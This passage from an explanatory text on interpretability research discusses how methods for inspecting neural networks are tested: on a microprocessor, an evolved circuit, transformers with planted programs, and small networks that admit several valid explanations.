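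Editing the original weights is a more direct test of whether an explanation applies to the original network. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this with their targeted version of parameter decomposition. They used the beginnings of two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which their 12-layer model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components that the model uses on these prompts and left the rest of each weight matrix in a single catch-all component.

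If a component reads one thing and writes another, swapping what two components write should swap the model's completions. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this with the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They chose two pairs of components that were each specific to one of the prompts, swapped their writing directions and adjusted their strengths. The edited model completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np". Its predictions hardly changed on most other text, even where it had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The method's training does not reward components for producing this result when swapped, so this is good evidence that they correspond to something in the original weights.

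They tried the swap on only these two pairs, and a short memorised phrase is an easy case. The method could also miss some of the mechanisms behind a behaviour if the network implements it more than once. If a few mechanisms are enough to reproduce the output, training can leave their backups in the catch-all component, where nobody will examine them.

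## Inspection tested on a microprocessor, an evolved circuit and networks with known programs

An inspector who overlooks a backup or mistakes a unit's job may never find out, because nobody has a correct account of the network to compare with. One remedy is to try the same methods on a system that people already understand completely. If the methods give a wrong or uninformative answer, either the methods or the inspector's reading of the results must be at fault. Another remedy is to choose a system small enough to test every part and many combinations of parts.

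### Every transistor in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) took the first route in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as their test system. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, then applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

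Engineers have a good explanation of how this chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off, and an arithmetic unit operates on numbers held in small stores called registers. Each of these modules consists of simpler circuits, such as adders. Those circuits consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

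For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

By the usual logic of lesion studies, the 186 transistors whose removal stops only one game are specific to that game, and some of them might be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding, and the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games.

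Correct data can lead to this wrong conclusion. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong shifts a number one place to the right while starting up. Damage to a transistor that helps with shifting will then stop Donkey Kong but not the other two. Among these three games, only Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but a fourth game that also shifts numbers would fail too, and the transistor's label would have to change even though the chip had not. A double dissociation does not prevent this mistake, because a transistor whose damage stops only Donkey Kong and another whose damage stops only Space Invaders would form one.

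The choice of replacement value matters in this experiment, as it does in a neural network. A transistor that is on throughout start-up counts as harmless, even if forcing it off would stop every game.

The other analyses also produced orderly results.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types, including some that store a state and some that invert a signal | There is only one physical type of transistor |
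| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Correlating transistors with one another | Pairs look almost independent, but larger groups do not | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
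| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | This is true, but the analysis missed the reverse influence in Pitfall |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are true, and sorting transistors by their connections separated ones with different roles. But the results did not reveal a decoder or an adder. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment.

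### Better behaviours or better parts

The games ran for ten seconds without a player. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) object that such a fragment hardly counts as behaviour. They add that the analysis would also have failed with a complete recording of a person playing, because the analysts had no hypothesis about the behaviour and so no way to choose among countless patterns. They argue that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the figures on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, before asking how the chip produces them.

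This advice suits a brain better than a general-purpose chip. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program the chip reads, and the same chip also runs Pitfall. Someone who analysed the game, however well, would learn mostly about the software.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned much more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, or had controlled exactly which code it was running. They kept to the games because biologists have no such control over a brain. If one program only added numbers and another only compared them bit by bit, both would need the clock, the registers and the circuits that fetch instructions. The transistors that only the first program needed would include the ones that carry a digit from one column to the next, which belong to a real part of the adder. But someone has to know that the chip has these two operations before they can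 write the programs. Csordás and colleagues already knew which operations to look for when they searched for separate addition and multiplication modules, because they had chosen the tasks themselves.

Choosing larger parts might also have helped. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that one could describe the chip module by module, then use the wiring to assemble a hierarchical description that would satisfy an electrical engineer. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy would summarise the brain at all. Jonas and Kording are more sceptical about lesioning large parts. Disabling the whole graphics chip might show roughly what it is for, but in their view knowing where a function is located is only the very beginning of understanding it.

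Lesions could probably have confirmed much of the engineers' account, but only if the inspector already knew which programs to run and which parts to lesion. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording themselves say that if they had known the chip had adders, they could have searched for them.

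The chip was easier to inspect than a trained network in one respect, because its designers gave it real modules and a trained network may have none. But someone inspecting a language model can write whatever inputs they need to test a hypothesis, which is more control than Jonas and Kording allowed themselves.

### A connection that matters more than its neuron

Another reply is that the problem lies in damaging one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small neural network with 12 inputs and six possible actions to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Nobody knew in advance how it worked, but it was small enough for them to silence every neuron and cut every connection, individually and in many combinations.

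The most damaging single lesion cut the connection from one output neuron to itself. Yet silencing that neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did almost no harm. The neuron stands for "no action". One input excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, the neuron is selected too often and the player stands still. Removing the input connection as well keeps the neuron quiet, and play recovers.

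| | Input connected | Input cut |
|---|---|---|
| Self-connection intact | plays | plays |
| Self-connection cut | freezes | plays |

If playing counts as 1 and freezing as 0, the interaction effect of the two cuts is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. It is also −1 for *a* × *b*, where the output needs both units, although this network works without either connection. The sign of an interaction effect therefore does not identify the relation that produced it.

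Fakhar and Hilgetag scored each part by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If all the parts are removed and then restored one by one, a part's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it returns, taken over every possible order. In the simplified table, the self-connection changes nothing if it returns first and turns freezing into playing if it returns second, so its value is +1/2. The input connection causes freezing if it returns first and changes nothing if it returns second, so its value is −1/2, although cutting it alone would have suggested that it was irrelevant.

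In the real network, Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated these values from 1,000 random orders. The self-connection had the highest value of any connection, and the input connection had a large negative one. They point out that such a value measures how much a part contributes, but not what it computes. They had to examine the activity of the neurons involved to find the mechanism.

The method would probably not have made the microprocessor study succeed. The chip has more than six million pairs of transistors, and even more groups of three or more. Even a perfectly accurate score for each transistor's contribution to starting Donkey Kong would not show which transistors form an adder.

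### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) described an electronic circuit that had no blueprint. Thompson inspected it in much the same way as a neural network, by fixing the outputs of its parts and seeing what failed.

The circuit occupies 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, on which software sets what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from. It was evolved to give a steady high output for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low output for the other. Thompson began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that control these cells. In each generation, a program tested every setting on the real chip, kept the best, and bred the rest of the next generation from the better ones with random changes. After 5,000 generations, the circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The circuit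 has no clock, and each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

To find the cells that mattered, Thompson's program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1 and kept the clamp if performance did not suffer. It repeated this until no more cells could be clamped without hurting performance, which left 32. In one corner of the circuit, clamping any single cell did too little damage for the test to detect, but clamping all of them did obvious damage. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Ablation studies of neural networks can miss small effects that add up in the same way.

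Some of the 32 cells had no connected path through which they could influence the output. Clamping these cells mostly had milder effects than in the popular version of the story, where the circuit stopped working without them. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner produced unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded operation. Two active connections ran through that cell, although its own output went nowhere. A fuller analysis from 1999 describes the overall effect of clamping such cells as a less reliable output that occasionally and briefly took the wrong value, though the circuit could still tell the tones apart.

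The 1999 investigators first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, which gave them a diagram with three parts, A, B and C, where C produces the output. They found that the circuit responds to the length of each high pulse in the input, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. When the input goes high, A and B settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds, and C also stays constant while the input is high. When the input falls, the output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds.

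The pulse must therefore leave some trace of its length in a circuit that appears completely inactive while the pulse lasts. To check for activity, the investigators measured power consumption, which fell to its resting level. They also probed every feedback loop and built a detector for extremely short pulses, and found no signal with either.

They then simulated the circuit, trying many time delays and stray capacitances, and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit could distinguish the tones. The diagram of the gates and their connections was correct, but it evidently left out something the behaviour depended on.

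The investigators learned more from the circuit's history. They went back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as where a cell took an unused input from.

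Similar oscillations occurred in part A of the final circuit. Parts B and C use the first 100 nanoseconds of these oscillations to produce a steady output, and the investigators could reproduce this step in simulation. This step depends on precise delays in the signals from A. All the puzzling cells lie on or next to the paths of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells, so the cells seem to fine-tune the timing.

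The investigators could not explain how the length of a pulse sets the starting state of part A. They ruled out hidden circuit activity and heating, among other causes. Their best guess was that some unknown capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

They could still judge whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after working for a long time, which matters to an engineer. Every high pulse forces all the gates back to the same fixed state, so a slow build-up towards failure is highly unlikely. This conclusion doesn't require knowing what each part does, or even assuming that the parts have separate functions. But it doesn't rule out other kinds of failure. Thompson had found that at 43 °C, about 12 degrees warmer than when the circuit evolved, the output for the fast tone was no longer steady. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

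Trained neural networks do not have hidden physical influences of this kind. Software computes every activation from the weights and the input, so a second copy behaves the same apart from small rounding differences, and units cannot affect each other without a connection. The closer parallel is with simplified descriptions of the network, since two networks with the same graph of weight strengths can behave differently, just as two circuits with the same logic diagram did. Copies of a network saved earlier in training could also serve as its ancestors.

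### Transformers with a planted program

To test inspection methods on neural networks, researchers build transformers that run a known program, such as those that Tracr (2023) compiles. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to implement a known circuit, which in most cases came from Tracr.

The training swaps intermediate values between inputs. Suppose a program counts the letter *a* in its input and then answers whether the count exceeds two. On "aaab" the count is 3, so the answer is yes. Replacing that count with 1, the count for "abbb", changes the answer to no. One part of the transformer is assigned to the count. Training replaces that part's activation on "aaab" with its activation on "abbb" and rewards the transformer for also changing its answer to no. InterpBench uses a stricter version that also penalises parts outside the planted circuit for affecting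 the answer. The original version failed to produce transformers that correctly implemented the circuits.

When a network's true circuit is known, researchers can check how well automatic methods find it. ACDC replaces the signal on each connection in turn and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which is much faster, and one version uses integrated gradients. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the units or connections. On InterpBench, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, but its lead over edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. In these models, the faster method seems to be nearly as accurate.

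MIB, a benchmark from 2025, standardised such comparisons. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the slope-based method EAP-IG-inputs had the best average performance on it, and other slope-based methods remained competitive. A high average does not show that a method would recover a planted circuit. When a model has no planted circuit, a test can only measure how well the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and more than one circuit may do that.

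### Whether the score prefers the right circuit

A search method can find the right circuit and still reject it if another circuit scores higher. The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports several checks together.

For example, suppose a planted program adds two signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the next neuron also receives the output of the neuron described above that always outputs 5, so it computes ReLU(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + 5 − 5). On one input, *s*₁ is 2 and *s*₂ is 1, so the neuron outputs 3 when the network is intact. The average of *s*₂ over all inputs is 0.5. The table compares two candidate circuits of equal size.

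| Units kept | Output with the third unit at zero | Output with the third unit at its mean |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 0 | 3 |
| *s*₁ and the constant neuron | 2 | 2.5 |

Under zero ablation, the wrong circuit comes closer to the intact output. Under mean ablation, the right one reproduces it exactly.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests for this problem using the specified circuits in InterpBench. It sets up pairs of candidates matched in size, one of which is known to be better, and checks whether the worse one can receive the better score. The test involves no search, so any wrong ranking must come from the score itself. Earlier work had challenged published circuits by looking for inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

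Some studies treat a circuit that people found by hand as the correct answer. *S^3martCirc* (2026) measures the percentage of heads in the Mary-and-John circuit that each method recovers, and calls that circuit the ground truth. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that some of the circuit's documented backups hardly respond when the name movers are missing. If a head in the published circuit does not belong there, a method that correctly leaves it out will score lower. Agreement with the published circuit is evidence that a method can reproduce the findings of careful researchers, but showing that those findings match the network's actual mechanism requires a network with a planted program.

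### How entangled the test networks are

Networks with planted programs are probably much less entangled than ordinary ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between units in most of the Tracr networks they tested. InterpBench's networks are more realistic because they have been trained, but InterpBench describes them as very small, with a single algorithm in each. A language model runs many computations at once, and these compete for the same neurons and directions.

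The swap training also discourages compensation, because the loss is low when replacing a part's activation changes the answer exactly as the program specifies. If another unit made up for the change, the answer would stay the same and the loss would rise. The finished networks should therefore contain little compensation, so a method's success on them is little evidence that it works on networks where compensation is common.

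InterpBench argues that methods which fail on its models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. That seems a reasonable warning, although a method could in principle depend on some regularity that only large networks have. It is much less safe to infer that a method which passes will work on advanced models, since it can pass on these small networks without facing the main difficulties.

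*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants behaviours in a real language model by adding small trainable units to its existing weights. Training examples of one chosen behaviour update only a reserved set of these units, while all other examples update every added unit. Any circuit for the behaviour among the added units should therefore lie inside the reserved set. The researchers check this by ablating the set on new prompts.

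This makes the surroundings more realistic but the answer less exact, because the researchers know which set of units contains the circuit but not which units in the set belong to it. They can check whether a proposed circuit falls inside the set, but they cannot count the units it missed. The training still confines the behaviour to a place chosen in advance, unlike ordinary training. Units also still interact to some degree. Those in the planted set may suppress the behaviour once the other added units are removed, so the whole set can fail a sufficiency test that a smaller part of it passes.

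## When several explanations fit the same network

When nobody has planted a program in a network, two different explanations of it may pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) likewise call an explanation of a network identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria.

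Having several explanations is often harmless. The same program can be sorting a list of names and making a long series of comparisons and swaps, and both descriptions are true. Renaming is harmless too, since a neuron that is on when a light is off carries the same information as one that is on when the light is on. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that changing the coordinates of a circuit's variables, or adding a variable that never affects the output, gives a new circuit that fits the network just as well.

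Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification and still conflict. The explanations may describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two accounts of one logic gate

The logic gate XOR answers yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Here is a network that computes it with five neurons. The inputs *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, and the first layer has three neurons:

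- *n* = ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), which is 1 when neither input is on
- *b* = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 when both are on
- *d* = ReLU(*x* − *y*), which is 1 when only *x* is on

The second layer computes *p* = ReLU(*d* − *n* − *b*) and *q* = ReLU(1 − *d* − *n* − *b*). The output is *p* + *q*, and a value of 1 or more means yes.

| *x*, *y* | *n* | *b* | *d* | *p* | *q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
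| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One inspector says the network checks for "neither" (*n*) and "both" (*b*) and answers yes if both checks fail. Another says it checks for "only *x*" (*p*) and "only *y*" (*q*) and answers yes if either check succeeds.

The usual test of such claims is the interchange intervention, which replaces a value computed on one input with the value from another, in both the network and the proposed algorithm, and compares their outputs. If *n* receives its value from (0, 0) while the network runs on (1, 0), the answer should change from yes to no under the first account, and the output does fall to 0. If *q* receives its value from (0, 1) while the network runs on (0, 0), the answer should change from no to yes under the second account, and the output does rise to 1.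 The outputs also match for all other swaps, so both accounts have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

Each account correctly describes one layer and omits the other, so it is false only if presented as the network's whole method.

A single layer can be ambiguous too. On ordinary inputs, *n* and *b* are never both 1, so "yes if both are 0" and "yes if they are equal" fit all four inputs equally well. Setting both to 1 gives an output of 0, so the first of these two readings is right.

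### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search through the possible explanations, which they did in both of the orders that interpretability researchers use.

The first approach is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

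The second order is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers tried the two algorithms that fit the five-neuron example, "at least one input is on, but not both" and "only the first or only the second is on". They searched all groups of neurons and found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

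They repeated the search on many networks trained to compute various gates. The table gives the median number of explanations, leaving out networks where the search found none.

| | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation when the analysis started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when it started from algorithms. To save time, the circuit search skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network, so the true number of explanations is higher than the number counted.

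Some of these explanations differ only in name. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, so they describe the same computation. The other two are also renamings of each other, and they only add a redundant second check that at least one input is on. The large totals therefore overstate the number of different algorithms. However, "at least one, but not both" and "only the first or only the second" both passed, and renaming cannot turn one into the other.

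The implications of these results for large models are unclear. Networks that had to compute more gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to perform far more than four tasks, but it also has far more parts. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these becomes a valid circuit for the whole network when all of the earlier layers are kept.

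### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the five-neuron network, each variable of the algorithm has its own neuron. Researchers often cannot assume this, so they train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap the values of some of these coordinates between inputs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in practice amount to rotations.

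Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is 0 or 1, and each possible input has its own number. The map can give the activations on input 17 the coordinates (0, 17), the variable's value and the input's number. Swapping in a value of 1 from another input gives (1, 17). No input has these coordinates, so the map can convert them into any activations that no input produces, including some that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. If the other input's value is also 0, the swap changes nothing, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

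This trick depends on four assumptions. It must be possible to number the inputs, as it is with pieces of text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that the map can recover the input from the activations. Every answer must be reachable from some activations in every layer. The network must also have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. None of these assumptions requires the network to compute the variable, because the map computes it.

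Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used a version of the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm whose one variable recorded the order of the names. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet a non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size when their weights were random, even though such models cannot do the task. As with the autoencoders trained on random networks, a good score did not depend on anything the network had learned.

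The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that one can learn it from a limited number of examples. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that only memorises what to do with each name should fail like this, so testing on new material helps guard against such maps.

Restricting the map to linear functions also prevents the trick, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues lean towards taking this as support for the linear assumption, but say they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

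If the assumption is wrong, a linear search can miss a variable that the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but it identifies no pretrained language model in which a non-linear representation had been shown to play such a causal role. A strict limit on the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, because both accounts of the five-neuron network pass without any map.

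### Changing behaviour through an inactive pathway

An earlier dispute concerned linear maps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) showed that intervening along one direction can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their toy network has three neurons. On input *x*, *h*₁ and *h*₃ both equal *x*, and *h*₂ is always 0. The output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which equals *x*. The network therefore ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ would affect the output if it were ever active. The table shows the results of running the network on 1 with some activations copied from a run on 5.

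| Copied from the run on 5 | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The signal normally travels through *h*₃, even though the last row looks like a complete success. The chosen direction combines *h*₁, which varies without affecting the output, with *h*₂, which can affect the output but is normally constant. Copying the variation in *h*₁ along this direction switches on *h*₂.

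Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP to carry the order of the names in the Mary-and-John task, then repeated the intervention using only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream.

| Copied from a sentence with the names in the other order | Fall in the right name's lead | Predictions flipped |
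|---|---|---|
| All activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than copying all of its activations, which should make an inspector suspicious. The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger, and further experiments supported its role in the model. Makelov and colleagues also showed that some methods for editing facts can work through inactive pathways. This would explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

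In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". (Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the original paper.) They consider the effect an ordinary fact about distributed representations and argue that the test for it can reject good explanations. In the toy network, *h*₃ is plainly the right direction. But keeping only the part of it that affects the output through the output weights lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so *h*₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

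The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspicious direction, so here the right direction does worse on the test than the wrong one. Rescaling the readable part to length 1 first gives 5 for both directions, so both pass. Either way, the test cannot identify the right direction in this network, although a network with a single output number is an extreme case.

Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 result as a failed search. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so a direction that flips only 4.2% of predictions has not captured much. This is a fair reason not to conclude from that experiment that inactive pathways are common. The argument doesn't resolve the problem in the toy network, where the wrong direction completely controls the output.

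Méloux and colleagues suggest that the two sides want different things from an explanation. Either direction works for someone who wants to control the output, but someone who wants to know how the model normally produces it needs to rule out the inactive pathway. The proof by Sutter and colleagues extends this problem, since their maps also succeed by putting the network into states that no ordinary input produces.

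### Alternative circuits in language models

Until recently, the most thorough searches for rival explanations covered only tiny networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of neurons like those researchers report as explanations, in pretrained language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is expected if the test is whether a group can change the answer, because many different interventions can overturn a narrow lead.

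The opposite may hold for circuits that have to preserve the answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some of them must produce almost the same output. If the network scores the right answer well above the others, small differences in output do not change the prediction, so a confident model should allow more of these alternative circuits. But the proof shows only that such circuits exist, and the intact network may not rely on all of them.

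Sometimes several explanations fit because the network contains several real circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which parallel pathways produced the same answer while the model reasoned step by step. An inspector who found only one of these pathways would have a true but incomplete explanation.

The circuit an inspector finds also depends on the examples and the size of the units. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are consistent within a task, but unrelated tasks have largely the same circuits because they share most of the MLPs. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but not consistent within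 it. An inspector can therefore find a stable circuit that reveals little about the particular task, or a task-specific circuit that may not cover the task in general.

Explaining how one network does a job does not show how another network does it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that reported with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps. This set had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

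### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

One could try to decide between explanations by always choosing the smallest circuit that works, but that circuit is hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, finding the smallest circuit that preserves an MLP's answer on even one input is intractable. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows reasonably with the size of the case. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every input. Finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate or patch to change an answer is also intractable. For many of these problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation.

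Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which preserves the answer and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. If the full network gives the right answer and the empty one does not, removing neurons one at a time, in any order, must break the circuit at some point. Testing the network with the first half of the neurons removed shows which half of the order contains such a break, and repeating this narrows it down to one neuron. The circuit just before that neuron is removed is quasi-minimal. For 1,000 neurons, the search takes about ten tests. However, the resulting circuit may contain many neurons it does not need, and a different order may give a different circuit.

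These results concern the worst case. Proofs of intractability typically encode another hard problem in the weights of a specially built network, so a fast method that worked on every network would solve that problem too. The proofs do not show that trained networks are equally hard to search, and Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Nobody has shown that they do, though, so a fast search on a real model is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested every combination of attention heads, but only for 14 of the heads in GPT-2 small, which already required 16,384 combinations.

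### Choosing between explanations

Even a perfect search for the simplest explanation might not leave only one. Both accounts of the five-neuron network use two variables and one step to combine them, so they are equally simple. When explanations differ slightly in size, the smaller one is not necessarily right. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. There is also no reason to expect trained networks to be as simple as possible, and some learn the same operation twice.

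New interventions are a better way to choose between explanations, because two that make the same predictions for every ordinary input may make different ones when the inspector changes the network's internal state. Setting both *n* and *b* to 1 ruled out one reading of the five-neuron network. Such a test is most convincing when the inspector fixes the explanation and its alignment map first, then tries inputs or combinations of swaps that were not used to find them. Méloux and colleagues also favour requiring an explanation to account for the units it leaves out. Neither account of the five-neuron network would then be complete, and the inspector would have to describe both layers.

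Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with forms of mechanics that start from different basic quantities, and any of them will do because their predictions are identical. Two explanations of a network may not be interchangeable, because they can suggest different changes to it. Suppose someone wants the five-neuron network to stop answering yes when only *x* is on. Using the account based on *p* and *q*, they could silence *p*, which works and leaves every other answer unchanged. The account based on *n* and *b* passed the same tests, but it has no part they could remove to get this result.

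## What a partial inspection can be used for

An incomplete explanation of a network may still be useful, even when an inspector cannot settle which explanation is right. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this view in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025). The team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its goal and proposed judging methods by proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger aim. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on lowering their reconstruction error, but found it unclear what a lower error meant because nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular use. The team learned more from tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

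A proxy task can also mislead. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that the proposal never explains how researchers would notice that a task no longer served its aim. Editing a fact, removing an ability and finding a planted fault can all be scored. Ruling out a fault is much harder to score, although it is what many people most want from an inspection.

### Editing a fact

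To correct a wrong or outdated fact in a language model, it seems natural to find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there. A common way to look for the place is causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. The inspector runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The inspector adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and runs the sentence again. The probability falls to 0.001.
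3. The inspector repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations at one token in a few adjacent layers.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of scores:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

If restoring one place raised the probability to 0.47, its score would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. Ablation measures the loss from removing a signal, whereas causal tracing measures the gain from restoring one.

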